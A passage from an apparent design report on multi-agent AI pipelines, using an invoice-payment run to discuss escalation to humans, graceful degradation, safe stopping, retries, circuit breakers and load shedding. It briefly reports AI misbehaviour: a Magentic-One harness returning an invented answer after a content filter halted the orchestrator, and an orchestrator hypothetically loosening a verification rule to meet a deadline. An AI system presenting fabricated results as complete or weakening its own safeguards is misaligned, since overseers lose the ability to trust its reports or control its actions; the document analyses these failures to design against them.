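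If the treasury officer caught bad payments at the same rate, pₕ would be about 3 percent instead of 1, and the break-even point would rise from €500 to about €1,000. The real figure could be much better or worse, because the detection rate varied from 8 to 75 percent between tasks and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The advanced programmers also fixed more of the defects (57 percent) than the beginners did (17 percent).

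Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, but a company that asks for faster reviews to shorten its queue may still get worse reviews.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed. They fixed only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence, though it fits older research on how people supervise reliable machines.

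A more accurate agent could therefore make its reviewer less careful. *Who Should Do What?* presents a mathematical model of delegation in which the reviewer prefers to avoid effort and adjusts it to the AI's accuracy. A delegator shouldn't assume that pₕ will stay the same when it replaces an agent with a better one.

### What to put in an escalation message

A message that reads "Please review invoice 4471" leaves the officer to work out what might be wrong. The officer may then open the invoice, see nothing unusual and approve it. A more useful message asks for a specific decision and says how to check the doubtful fact:

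| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pay Harlow Limited €4,000 to its old account, pay the new account, or hold the payment? |
| Evidence | The invoice gives an account ending in 3310; the register, read at 14:20, has one ending in 8852 |
| What nobody knows | Whether Harlow has really changed its account |
| How to find out | Call Harlow on the number in its signed contract |
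| Current state | No money has gone to Harlow today, and payments to other suppliers are continuing |
| Reply deadline | 16:40; without a reply, the payment stays on hold and the final report lists it as unpaid |

The message should include the original invoice and register entry. The full log should be available separately, as with a handover to a second worker. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long display of the agent's steps.

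The same work tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final decisions weren't meaningfully more accurate. So a well-organized message may mainly save the officer time, which is still valuable because shorter reviews shorten the queue.

To improve accuracy, the message probably needs to direct the officer to evidence the agent didn't have, such as Harlow's answer on the phone. For a very large payment, the orchestrator could also withhold its recommendation until the officer has decided.

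### If nobody replies

The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner had asked the wrong person for help, with no deadline for an answer and nobody else to ask. Every escalation needs a deadline, a second person to ask, and a default action in case no one answers.

The orchestrator should set deadlines by working backwards from the time when a decision stops being useful. If a payment must be complete by 17:00 and takes up to 20 minutes, the officer has to decide by 16:40. The orchestrator could ask the officer at 15:30, ask a deputy at 16:00, and apply the default at 16:40. Meanwhile, it should continue work that doesn't depend on the answer.

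Silence must not count as approval, because an officer who is in a meeting and one who has read the message and agrees may both send no reply. If nobody replies about a suspicious payment, the default should be to hold it, even if this leads to a late fee. In other cases, doing nothing is more dangerous. If a login may have been stolen, for example, the safer default is to block it and restore access later.

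The worker also needs to be able to carry out the default without contacting anyone, because an event that creates many questions can also cut the connection to the people who would answer them. The San Francisco power cut, for example, knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

If the orchestrator asks a second person, both may reply, and their decisions may conflict. The orchestrator should give both requests the same case number, accept the first valid decision, and tell the other person that the case is closed. If the deputy says at 16:20 to hold the payment and the officer says at 16:25 to pay it, the hold stands, though the officer can reopen the case if they disagree. If a reply arrives after the default has taken effect, the orchestrator should treat it as a new instruction and check it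 against the current state before acting.

### Keeping people able to take over

Escalation works only if the person at the top can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make this less likely. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who then get the hardest cases but no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice.

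An operator who takes over in an emergency has to work out what the system has been doing before deciding what to do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The invoice run could have the same problem. A treasury officer who used to check 200 invoices a week knew which suppliers often changed banks and what a forged invoice looked like. After a year of seeing only the cases that agents couldn't resolve, the officer may find it harder to recognize an unusual invoice. New staff may never learn how, because agents now do the simple work that staff used to learn from.

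Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegator occasionally give people tasks an agent could have done, to maintain their skills. They also suggest asking experts to explain their decisions or write down in advance what might go wrong, which makes it harder to approve a request without thinking. For junior staff, the system would track what each person can do and assign tasks slightly beyond that, with an agent helping less over time.

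The obvious objection is that practice takes up the time of people who are already scarce, and the company pays them for work an agent could do more cheaply. Practice can also delay real cases. If the officer normally gets four cases an hour and the orchestrator adds one practice case an hour to the same queue, the average wait rises from 20 minutes to 50. Competitors that skip the practice will have lower costs, at least until they have a serious failure.

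Tomašev and colleagues don't estimate the cost or test whether the practice works. A little evidence suggests that practice with feedback helps. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. But the participants had also become more familiar with the software, and nobody tested whether the improvement lasted.

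The company can make practice less burdensome by scheduling it for quiet days and using old invoices with known errors. It can also limit practice to decisions a person will actually have to make. The officer needs to be able to tell whether the person on the phone is really from Harlow, and to run the most urgent payments by hand if the agents are unavailable, but doesn't need to stay quick at copying account numbers.

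## Delivering less, and stopping safely

At some point the orchestrator runs out of ways to finish the whole job. If the supplier register is still down at 16:00 and nobody has answered an escalation, the company won't pay all 200 invoices by 17:00. It can still safely pay some of them if somebody has decided beforehand which ones to pay.

### Weaker promises, fixed in advance

A system degrades gracefully if it has a list of progressively weaker guarantees, fixed before the work starts, each with the conditions under which it applies. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) formalizes this idea. The designer lists the constraints that the program should satisfy and gives each set of constraints its own specification, with stronger sets allowing fewer behaviors. If a fault or delay forces the program to a weaker set, it may also do things that are "undesired but tolerated".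 For example, a queue that normally hands out its oldest item may hand out the oldest one that no other program has locked.

Herlihy and Wing call this structure a relaxation lattice, and it can branch. If only the supplier register fails, the workers can pay the suppliers they have already checked. If only the bank's payment service fails, they can finish the checks and give a person a list of payments to make. Neither outcome is a weaker version of the other. Ten constraints that can each hold or fail give 1,024 combinations, so in practice a delegator has to pick a few and rank them.

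For the payment run, suppose that only 60 of the 200 invoices are strictly due today, and suppliers would charge a late fee on those. The list could look like this:

| Level | Promise | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay all 200 invoices | Workers have verified every account by 16:00, and the bank is accepting payments |
| 2 | Pay the verified invoices and report the rest | Some accounts are still unverified at 16:00 |
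| 3 | Pay only the verified invoices due today | There isn't time to pay every verified invoice |
| 4 | Give the treasury officer a prepared list to pay | The agents can't send payments, and the officer is free by 16:20 |
| 5 | Pay nothing more, and report | No other level applies, or the orchestrator can't tell which payments have gone out |

The orchestrator uses the highest level whose conditions hold. For example, if the payment worker sends four payments a minute, 200 payments take 50 minutes. If a bank outage ends at 16:40, the worker has time for at most 80, so it should pay the 60 that are due today.

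A fixed list can help even with failures that nobody foresaw, because its conditions describe what still works, so the orchestrator doesn't need to know what broke. Level 5 is available even when nothing else works. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, recommend graceful degradation for a similar reason. Fault-tolerant systems usually assume a limit on how many parts fail at once, and sometimes more parts fail than that.

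The orchestrator also needs a rule for when to stop trying and move down a level. Babu and Agrawal give recovery a budget of attempts, time, cost and depth, and an orchestrator could move down as soon as any of these runs out. Moving back up requires more care. If the bank's service returns at 16:30, after the officer has received the list, the agents must not resume paying until the officer has marked the payments already made and returned the list.

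### Rules that hold at every level

At all five levels, the company must never pay an invoice twice or pay an account that nobody has verified. Conditions like these, which must stay true whatever else changes, are called invariants.

Wang and colleagues describe a task by its desired outcome, its invariants, the actions the agent may take, and its budget. In these terms, degrading a task means replacing the desired outcome with an easier one while keeping the invariants. The set of permitted actions may shrink but must not grow. For example, if the payment worker loses its access to the bank, it should not be given the treasury officer's login.

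A lower level can need its own safeguards, as the officer's list at level 4 does. At the first three levels, idempotency keys prevent duplicates. At level 4 the officer types the payments into the bank's website, which doesn't use the harness's keys. If payment 121 was sent but got no reply, it must stay off the list until the bank confirms what happened, or the officer may pay it again.

A lower level may also need work that the full service never did, such as preparing that list. A program can't always return to a state in which it meets its whole specification, so the algorithm in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* (Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka, 2017) first adds new behaviors that satisfy only the critical requirements, then combines the result with the original program.

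The word "verified" needs a fixed meaning too. The finance manager may decide before the run that last night's copy of the register is good enough for long-standing suppliers. If the orchestrator makes that decision itself at 16:50, with 40 suppliers still unchecked, it weakens an invariant to meet a deadline.

### What the recipient must know

There are several ways to deliver less, and each requires a different disclosure:

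| Way of delivering less | Example | What the recipient must know |
|---|---|---|
| Partial results | Workers have checked 188 of 200 accounts | Which 12 are missing, and why |
| Older data | Workers use last night's copy of the register | The age of the copy, and which results rely on it |
| A weaker model or tool | A cheaper model reads the scans | Which scans it read, and how often it misreads similar ones |
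| Narrower authority | Agents may pay no more than €1,000 per invoice | Which payments are waiting, and who can approve them |
| Read-only work | Agents check invoices but change nothing | That no payments have gone out, and what remains to be done |

A partial result does the most damage when it looks complete. If the 12 unpaid invoices are worth €90,000, the company's bank balance will be €90,000 higher than the finance manager expects, and the manager may spend the difference. The report should therefore give the number of unpaid invoices and their total value.

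Giving only the date of older data may not make the risk clear. If staff removed a fraudulent entry from the register this morning, last night's copy still contains it, and a fraudulent invoice would match it. The report should mention that the workers couldn't see today's corrections.

Replacing a model can also make the rule for when to ask a human unreliable. Clinical audits by Chatrath and colleagues showed that two equally accurate models can need very different amounts of human review. If a cheaper model takes over, a confidence threshold set for the first model no longer applies. The orchestrator should send more of the new model's answers for review until somebody has tested it.

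The recipient is often another agent, which may drop a warning written in ordinary text when it summarizes the result. The harness should store the warning as a separate label on each result and copy it to everything that depends on that result. If an account number came from last night's register, the label should also appear on the payment, the ledger entry and the final report. Harlow Limited only needs to know when it will be paid.

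### An answer that no agent produced

The worst way to deliver less is to do it without telling anyone. Magentic-One's harness did this in the 25 runs where it printed a final answer even though a content filter had stopped the orchestrator.

Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search, so the result doesn't depend on the AI annotations in the rest of their study. The same search found no such crash in 126 failed runs of CaptainAgent. The collection contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often Magentic-One crashes in general. Always printing an answer may make sense for a benchmark, which needs something to mark, but a person who had delegated a real question would have received an invented answer with nothing to distinguish it from a genuine one.

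This also fails to meet a second definition of graceful degradation, used in *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* and earlier in *Fault-Tolerant Wait-Free Shared Objects* (Jayanti, Chandra and Toueg, 1992). Under this definition, when more components fail than a system can tolerate, the system may fail too, but only in the same way as its components. Magentic-One's orchestrator crashed, but the harness hid the crash and the system returned a wrong answer, which is a more severe failure because it is harder to detect.

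The harness should report the outcome as complete, partial, or no result, and give a reason for the last two. If there is no result, the answer field stays empty. Wang and colleagues count a specified refusal or escalation as safe termination, so a run that ends this way can still meet its safety requirements. In the payment run, it would be dangerous for the harness to send "Payment run complete" whenever the orchestrator's program ends, because if the orchestrator crashed at 16:30, the finance manager might go home with 80 invoices unpaid.

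### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Even a declared lower level can do harm if it relies on machinery nobody normally uses. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks, which it defines as different mechanisms for achieving the same result. An airport uses a fallback when its display boards fail and staff write the flights on whiteboards. Engineer Jacob Gabrielson based the article on an internal document from 2006, according to his 2019 blog post of the same name.

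The main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon had started showing shipping speeds for every product on its website. The speeds came from a supply chain database that couldn't handle so many requests, so each web server kept recent results in a cache. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up, and the whole website went down because its servers were waiting for replies. Amazon's warehouses needed the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

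Amazon argues from this and similar experiences that fallbacks are hard to test, because the conditions that trigger them are hard to reproduce. They can contain bugs for years before anyone notices, and by then the engineers may have forgotten how the code works. It also argues that a fallback must be worse than the main method in some way, or the company would use it all the time, so switching to it adds a second problem when something has already gone wrong.

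The article describes one outage in detail, which shows that a fallback can be worse than having no fallback. But it gives no count of fallbacks that worked. Successful fallbacks are probably less memorable, so engineers may overestimate how often fallbacks do harm.

One reply is to do less of the same work instead of switching to a different mechanism. Amazon's servers could have shown the pages without shipping speeds, which would have put no extra load on the database. Levels 2 and 3 of the payment run are similar, because the workers do their usual work for fewer invoices. Amazon's objections apply mainly to the officer's list at level 4, which is a true fallback with a different person, a different website and no idempotency keys.

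Another reply is to use the fallback regularly, which Amazon itself recommends when a system can't do without one. A service can run both methods all the time and choose between their answers at random, so that engineers notice if either breaks. In the payment run, the officer could pay 10 invoices from a prepared list every week, or about 500 a year. If a flaw in the list affected one payment in 100 at random, the officer would have a 99 percent chance of encountering it within the year. A single yearly drill with 10 invoices would give only a 10 percent chance.

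However, regular use on a small scale wouldn't reveal whether the fallback can carry the full load, and Amazon's website went down because its fallback couldn't. The company should also test occasionally whether the officer can get through 60 payments in the time available.

Sometimes a delegator can avoid needing a fallback by collecting data early. Amazon sends login credentials to its servers in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so a disruption in the delivery system doesn't immediately stop anything. The payment run could likewise copy the supplier register at 13:00 each time and always check against the copy. An outage at 15:00 would then not affect the run. But every run would miss corrections made after 13:00, even when the register is working.

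### Stopping in a safe state

If the orchestrator can't pay anyone safely, it should stop, but ending the program isn't enough. The agent that waited for Alex Turner stopped when its run ended, but it left an administrator's account under the wrong name.

Designers of automated cars face the same problem when a car can't finish its trip. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls the goal a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane or pull over first. Stopping in the lane is quick and needs few working parts, but it is dangerous in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. Pulling over gets the car to a safer place, but the car has to sense its surroundings and steer for longer, which may be impossible if its sensors have failed. Even cars that stop without a collision can cause trouble, as Waymo's did when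 they waited at dark junctions in San Francisco.

A useful test of a safe state is whether anything would get worse if nobody touched the system until the next morning. A payment run that halts abruptly at 16:30 can fail this test in several ways. Payments still in the bank's queue will go out with nobody watching. Payments that have gone out but aren't in the ledger will look unpaid, so an accountant may pay them again. An orderly stop would go like this:

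1. The orchestrator starts no new payments and asks the bank to cancel any doubtful ones still in the queue.
2. It asks the bank about every payment without a confirmed outcome, and marks those it can't resolve as unknown.
3. It posts the missing ledger entries for confirmed payments.
4. It withdraws the workers' access to the bank and the register.
5. It sends the finance manager a list of what the company has paid, what it hasn't, and what is unknown.

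The order depends on why the run is stopping. If a worker is sending money to the wrong accounts, the orchestrator should cut off its access first and clean up afterwards. A program should be able to carry out all five steps without a language model, because the model may be what has failed. In the Magentic-One crashes, for example, an orchestrator that relied on the model to stop the run might have triggered the same content filter again.

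Wang and colleagues point out that stopping can preserve safety but prevent the task from being completed. An orchestrator that stopped at every doubt would never pay a fraudster, but the company would regularly pay late fees on 60 invoices.

### Air France 447

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so when its automation fails, the pilots have to take over more of the work. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority, BEA, shows how such a handover can go wrong.

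Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a degraded mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the plane (losing lift by raising the nose too far). The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude.

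In the original fault, none of the three speed displays was wrong for more than about a minute. But less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the copilots' inputs had taken the plane outside its safe limits. It stalled, never recovered, and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings first went wrong.

The copilots had little help in understanding what had happened. No message clearly indicated that the computers had found inconsistent speeds, and the guidance bars on their displays disappeared and came back several times. The copilots noticed that the speeds were missing, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. They had never practiced this procedure or manual flying at high altitude in a real aircraft.

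The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated the measurement that triggers the warning as invalid and stopped the warning, so silence could mean that the plane was flying far too slowly.

The BEA concluded that the safety model had relied on pilots first controlling the plane and then quickly diagnosing the fault. In this accident, losing control made the diagnosis harder, so both defenses failed together. It also listed many other contributing factors, including the copilots' control inputs and the aviation industry's poor understanding of icing in the probes, so it is impossible to know whether a clearer message would have saved the plane.

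The officer's list at level 4 is also a sudden handover, and its timing matters. If the officer needs 30 seconds per payment, the 60 invoices due today take half an hour. Handing over at 16:20 leaves 10 minutes to spare, but if the orchestrator keeps trying until 16:50, the officer can pay only 20. The handover message should list the automatic checks that have stopped working, because the officer may otherwise assume the bank's system will still catch a duplicate. It should also give the officer an action that is safe to take before understanding the problem, such as refusing to pay anyone who isn't on the list.

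### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state, so the company that supplies the system has to work out what it means for each use. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but doesn't make them compulsory.

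Neither article applies yet. The rules for uses such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the amended *Article 113* sets a date of 2 August 2028. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Paying a company's suppliers isn't one of the listed high-risk uses, so the payment run would probably fall outside both articles.

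## Keeping recovery from spreading the failure

A response that makes sense for one subtask can do harm when many workers use it at once. If the supplier register slows down, each worker has a good reason to resend its lookup, but together the extra lookups can stop the register.

### Retries that multiply

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, gives the example of a request that passes through three layers of software to reach a database. Each layer tries a failed request up to four times, so if the database is overloaded, one user click can cause 64 attempts on it (4 × 4 × 4).

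The orchestrator, the bank-details worker and the harness could form the same kind of stack. If each layer allows four attempts, the attempts multiply, and 200 lookups could become 12,800.

Even a slight overload can grow this way. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later, when another 10,100 new requests arrive. The server then rejects 200, and a second after that 300.

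Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the book, describes three limits on retries. A request gets at most three attempts. Only the layer directly above the overloaded service may retry, and when it gives up, it returns an error that tells the layers above not to try again. Each client retries only while retries make up less than 10 percent of its requests. If a service rejects nearly everything, three attempts per request would almost triple its load, while the 10 percent cap keeps the load at about 1.1 times normal. Even if three layers retried under this cap, the load would be at most about 1.1³ = 1.33 times normal, compared with 64 times.

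The cap works because isolated faults need few retries. If 12 of 200 lookups fail, the worker can retry all 12. If all 200 fail, it can retry only about 20, which is enough to find out whether the register has recovered.

An agent harness has to count all calls to the service, not just identical requests, because a model that rewords a failed lookup and sends it again is also retrying.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

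In a metastable failure, a system stays overloaded after the original cause is gone because its own reaction to the overload keeps it overloaded. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) provides the framework for this pattern, using examples from years of operating large systems.

One of its originators, Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, uses the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. It is stable at up to 500. Suppose the supplier register is such a service, and every program that uses it waits 30 seconds for an answer, then resends the lookup once:

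1. The register freezes for a minute, and at least 45,000 lookups pile up.
2. It comes back in perfect order and starts with the oldest lookups. The programs that sent them have already given up, so nobody uses the answers.
3. New lookups wait behind the old ones for more than 30 seconds, so their senders resend them too.
4. The register now receives 1,500 lookups a second and can answer only 1,000, so the queue keeps growing.

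The register is working at full speed, but almost none of its output is useful. If demand dropped from 750 new lookups a second to 600, resending would still raise the load to 1,200. The queue starts to shrink only when demand falls below 500, so operators may have to turn away most users before they can serve any of them properly.

If servers crash under load, recovery can require cutting traffic far below the level they normally handle. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Lowering the load to 9,000 almost certainly won't help, because most of the servers are down or restarting. If only a tenth are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. Operators should then raise it slowly, since freshly started programs are often slower and have no stored results to reuse.

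These failures also happen at smaller organizations. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports from organizations of all sizes and studied 22 metastable failures in depth. The count doesn't measure how often an overload becomes a metastable failure, because companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages.

Bronson and colleagues, quoted by Brooker (2021), consider the root cause to be "the sustaining feedback loop, rather than the trigger". Many triggers can cause the same state, so preventing one freeze of the register would not prevent the next. Running the register below 500 lookups a second would be safe but leave half its capacity unused. Charapko notes that avoiding the vulnerable range is sometimes impossible.

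Breaking the loop is often easier. The register could discard any lookup whose sender has stopped waiting. For this to work, each request has to carry its deadline, and Google recommends passing on the time that remains. If a server has 30 seconds and uses 7, it gives the next server 23. Cancellations should travel down the chain too, so an orchestrator that abandons a subtask should also stop the subagents working on it.

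### A constructed example with agents

Agents could create a similar loop by replanning. The following example is constructed, not a documented outage.

An orchestrator has 200 subtasks. Whenever one fails, the orchestrator replaces it with three new ones: find the cause, try another source, and compare the results. If a subtask fails with probability f and each failure creates k new subtasks, then n original subtasks lead to an expected total of

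n / (1 − fk),

as long as fk is less than 1. With f = 0.1 and k = 3, the total is about 286, which the system can manage.

Now suppose the model provider slows down for ten minutes and f rises to 0.4. Since fk is now 1.2, each round of subtasks is on average 20 percent larger than the last, growing from 200 to 240 to 288. When the provider recovers, f should fall back to 0.1, but the extra subtasks exceed the account's limit on model calls per minute. The orchestrator counts each rejected call as a failed subtask, so f stays at 0.4 and the replanning continues.

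Parts of this example do occur. The survey of agent operations by Wang and colleagues mentions "message storms", in which agents exchange so many messages that they exhaust the system's resources and the task fails. SagaLLM's runaway replanning in the tests by Perera and colleagues was a similar loop, but it didn't involve an overload.

Two rules would stop the loop. The orchestrator should treat "too many requests" as a reason to wait, not as a failed subtask. It should also replace a failed subtask with at most one new one unless it has evidence that splitting will help. With k = 1 and f = 0.4, the expected total is 333, and the total stays finite for any f below 1.

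### Circuit breakers

A service that never answers can do more damage than one that refuses immediately. Google gives the example of a system with 1,000 slots for handling requests. It receives 1,000 requests a second and each takes a tenth of a second, so only 100 slots are normally busy. Then 5 percent of requests stop finishing and hold their slots until they time out after 100 seconds. Those requests alone would need 5,000 slots, so about 80 percent of all requests fail.

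A circuit breaker prevents this by cutting off calls to a failing service. It is a small program between the workers and the service, with three states. For the supplier register, it might work like this:

| State | What happens to a lookup | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes to the register | If 10 of the last 20 lookups failed, the breaker opens |
| Open | It fails immediately, without reaching the register | After 60 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open |
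| Half-open | Three test lookups go through, and the rest fail immediately | If all three succeed, the breaker closes; if any fails, it opens again for two minutes |

The right thresholds depend on how often lookups fail on an ordinary day. If each lookup independently has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that 10 or more of 20 fail is about one in 90 million. With a threshold of 3 in 20, the breaker would have about an 8 percent chance of opening needlessly on any given batch.

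Workers that use the same service should share a circuit breaker so that they don't each have to detect an outage separately. While the breaker is open, the orchestrator should pause the affected subtasks, because replanning or reassigning them would only send more work to the same service.

Opening the breaker doesn't show whether payments already sent went through, and test calls to a payment service should be harmless status requests. To catch silent failures, such as the register returning last year's account numbers without an error, the breaker must also count failed checks.

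Google uses a gentler method in which each client compares how many requests it attempted in the last two minutes with how many the service accepted. Once it has attempted more than twice as many as were accepted, the client starts rejecting some of its own requests before sending them, and it rejects a larger share as the gap widens. Google found that this kept request rates stable, but the method may work poorly for clients that send requests only occasionally, as many agents do.

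Tomašev and colleagues use the term "circuit breaker" for cutting off a worker, rather than a service, when the worker's reputation drops suddenly or its behavior looks suspicious.

### Deciding what to drop

When a service can't handle all its requests, it has to reject some, and it should start with the least important. This is called load shedding. Google labels requests with one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded service rejects lower levels first. The invoice run could use the same levels:

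| Google's level | Meaning | Example in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Critical plus | Failure would have serious effects for users | Asking the bank about a payment that got no reply |
| Critical | Failure would be noticeable | Checking the accounts for the 60 invoices due today |
| Sheddable plus | The work can wait minutes or hours | Checking the accounts for the other 140 |
| Sheddable | The service may often be unavailable | Sending a second copy of a slow lookup |

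At Google, programs near the user usually set a request's criticality level, and the request passes that level on to any further requests it causes. In an agent system, the harness should likewise set the level and copy it to every subagent's calls. If workers could choose their own levels, a model told that its subtask was important might mark everything as critical.

Spreading the shortage evenly can be the worst choice. Each invoice needs several steps, so if the system rejects half of all requests at random, most invoices will get stuck at some step. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, an appendix to the same book, suggests sending the errors to a consistent subset of clients so that the others still get good service. The orchestrator could likewise set 100 invoices aside and finish the other 100.

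### One recovery budget for the whole task

Limiting the attempts on each subtask doesn't limit the total number of attempts. If every new subtask gets three attempts, an orchestrator can keep recovering forever by creating new subtasks. The delegator should therefore also set a recovery budget for the whole task.

For the invoice run, which has 1,200 operations, the finance manager might allow 120 repeated or replacement operations, €20 of extra model use, and no new recovery attempts after 16:40. The orchestrator divides this budget among the workers. If it gives the bank-details worker 30 attempts and that worker gives a subagent 10, the worker has 20 left. The harness counts the attempts, and no agent can add more to the budget.

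The orchestrator should reserve part of the budget for asking the bank about unresolved payments and preparing the treasury officer's list. Otherwise, the workers could use all of it trying to reach the register. When the unreserved part runs out, the orchestrator moves to a lower level of service or stops safely.

A budget can also end a run that one more attempt would have saved. A company should therefore base its budget on earlier runs. If most successful recoveries took one or two attempts, a sixth is probably a waste.

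### Subtasks that bounce between workers

Reassignment can become a loop as well. Suppose the orchestrator estimates that worker A has a 52 percent chance of handling a difficult batch and worker B has a 50 percent chance. A fails, so the orchestrator lowers its estimate for A to 42 percent and gives the batch to B. Then B fails, so the orchestrator lowers its estimate for B to 40 percent and returns the batch to A. If each handover takes five minutes, four handovers take 20 minutes without making either worker better at the job.

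Tomašev and colleagues warn about this kind of oscillation between workers that are only marginally qualified. They also warn that one failure could set off a wave of reassignments across a whole market of agents. They suggest three countermeasures but don't test them:

- In a cooldown period, agents must wait before they can bid on the task again. If A and B are the only candidates, the batch then has nowhere to go, which is a good reason to escalate. But a worker that failed because of a brief outage may be shut out just as it recovers.
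- Damped reputation updates make each failure count for less. If A's estimate dropped by only one point, A would keep the batch after its first failure. This delays the switching without ending it, since the two estimates can still fall in turn, and the orchestrator takes longer to notice that a worker has really broken.
- Rising fees make each further reassignment more expensive. If the fee starts at €1 and doubles each time, the fifth move costs €16. A delegator that wants to avoid the fee may also leave a subtask with a hopeless worker.

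For a small team, it is simpler to count failures per batch and escalate after two, as with the restart limits of supervisors.

Reassigning work can set off a wave of further reassignments even when every worker is good, because the extra work can overload the workers that receive it. Google describes a group of servers that handles 1,000 requests a second. When another group fails and its traffic moves over, the first group receives 1,200 requests a second, becomes overloaded, and soon successfully handles far fewer than 1,000. If worker A crashes with 50 unfinished invoices, the orchestrator should therefore put them in a queue and let the other workers take them as they have time.

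### How the shape of a team affects spread

A team's structure determines which agents a fault can reach. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested this in more than 29,000 runs by losing, delaying or altering messages between agents. They used 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair, with three models and three team structures:

- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
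- The hierarchical team has a supervisor that instructs the worker, checks the evidence and decides.
- The flat team is the sequential team with one addition: the worker's evidence also goes directly to the agent that decides.

With message faults, the flat team succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs, the sequential team in 3.3 percent and the hierarchical team in 3.2 percent. This looks like a strong argument against having an orchestrator, but the advantage came almost entirely from the extra route for evidence:

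| Fault | Flat team's advantage over the other two |
|---|---|
| The worker's evidence is lost on its way to be checked | 66.5–66.6 points |
| The worker's evidence is altered on its way to be checked | 41.3–42.3 points |
| An earlier message is lost or altered | Less than 0.7 points |

Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the handoff of evidence, where the flat team had a second, unaffected route. More faults at earlier stages would have narrowed the overall gap. In a follow-up test where the same fault affected every route, the flat team failed in all 18 runs, even with added protection.

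Strict marking also partly explains the other two teams' low scores. Some tasks required the delivered evidence to support the final answer, so a run could fail even with the right answer. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates is a simple remedy, and it raised success from 0 to 100 percent in a smaller test of those faults.

The second route did little for silent failures. Among runs with complete records, these ended 17.6 percent of the sequential team's runs and 16.6 percent of the flat team's. Most occurred when part of a message was missing or its meaning had changed, but the message still looked valid. To fix these faults, the receiving agent had to check whether the evidence was complete and consistent, then get it again from the source, because another copy of the altered evidence would repeat the error.

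So the results support adding a second route for important evidence, but they don't show that a team is better off without an orchestrator. Zhou and colleagues didn't test what happens when an orchestrator crashes, or whether a team without one can keep to a shared budget. An orchestrator is well placed to notice that six workers are all waiting for the same register, stop their retries, and cancel work that is no longer needed. But it can also spread its own mistakes to every worker, as when CaptainAgent's manager passed on garbled tasks.

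The invoice run can have both. The bank-details worker could send its list to the orchestrator and also directly to the program that releases payments, which would hold any payment where the two copies differ. This adds one connection, whereas letting the orchestrator and all six workers message one another would create 21, with more chances for message storms and for agents to get stuck waiting for each other. For similar reasons, Google recommends against servers at the same level forwarding requests to one another. A worker that can't handle a batch should return it to the orchestrator, not pass it to another worker.

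The orchestrator remains a single point of failure. The company can reduce the risk by keeping a replacement ready and storing the plan and the record of released payments outside the orchestrator. The replacement needs a new fencing token, or the original could resume and issue commands alongside it.

### Many workers on one model provider

Six workers that look varied may all depend on one company's model. If the provider goes down, all six stop, and so does any orchestrator or verifier that uses the same model. A provider's rules can have a similar effect. In the runs that Wang and colleagues scanned, a content filter stopped Magentic-One's orchestrator, and the same filter might have stopped a replacement that used the same provider.

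Using several providers helps only if work can move from one to another when a provider fails. Suppose each provider is available 99 percent of the time and fails independently. If a run needs all six workers and each uses a different provider, all six are available only 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent, of the time, compared with 99 percent if they share one provider. If every worker can instead switch between the same two providers, at least one provider is available 99.99 percent of the time.

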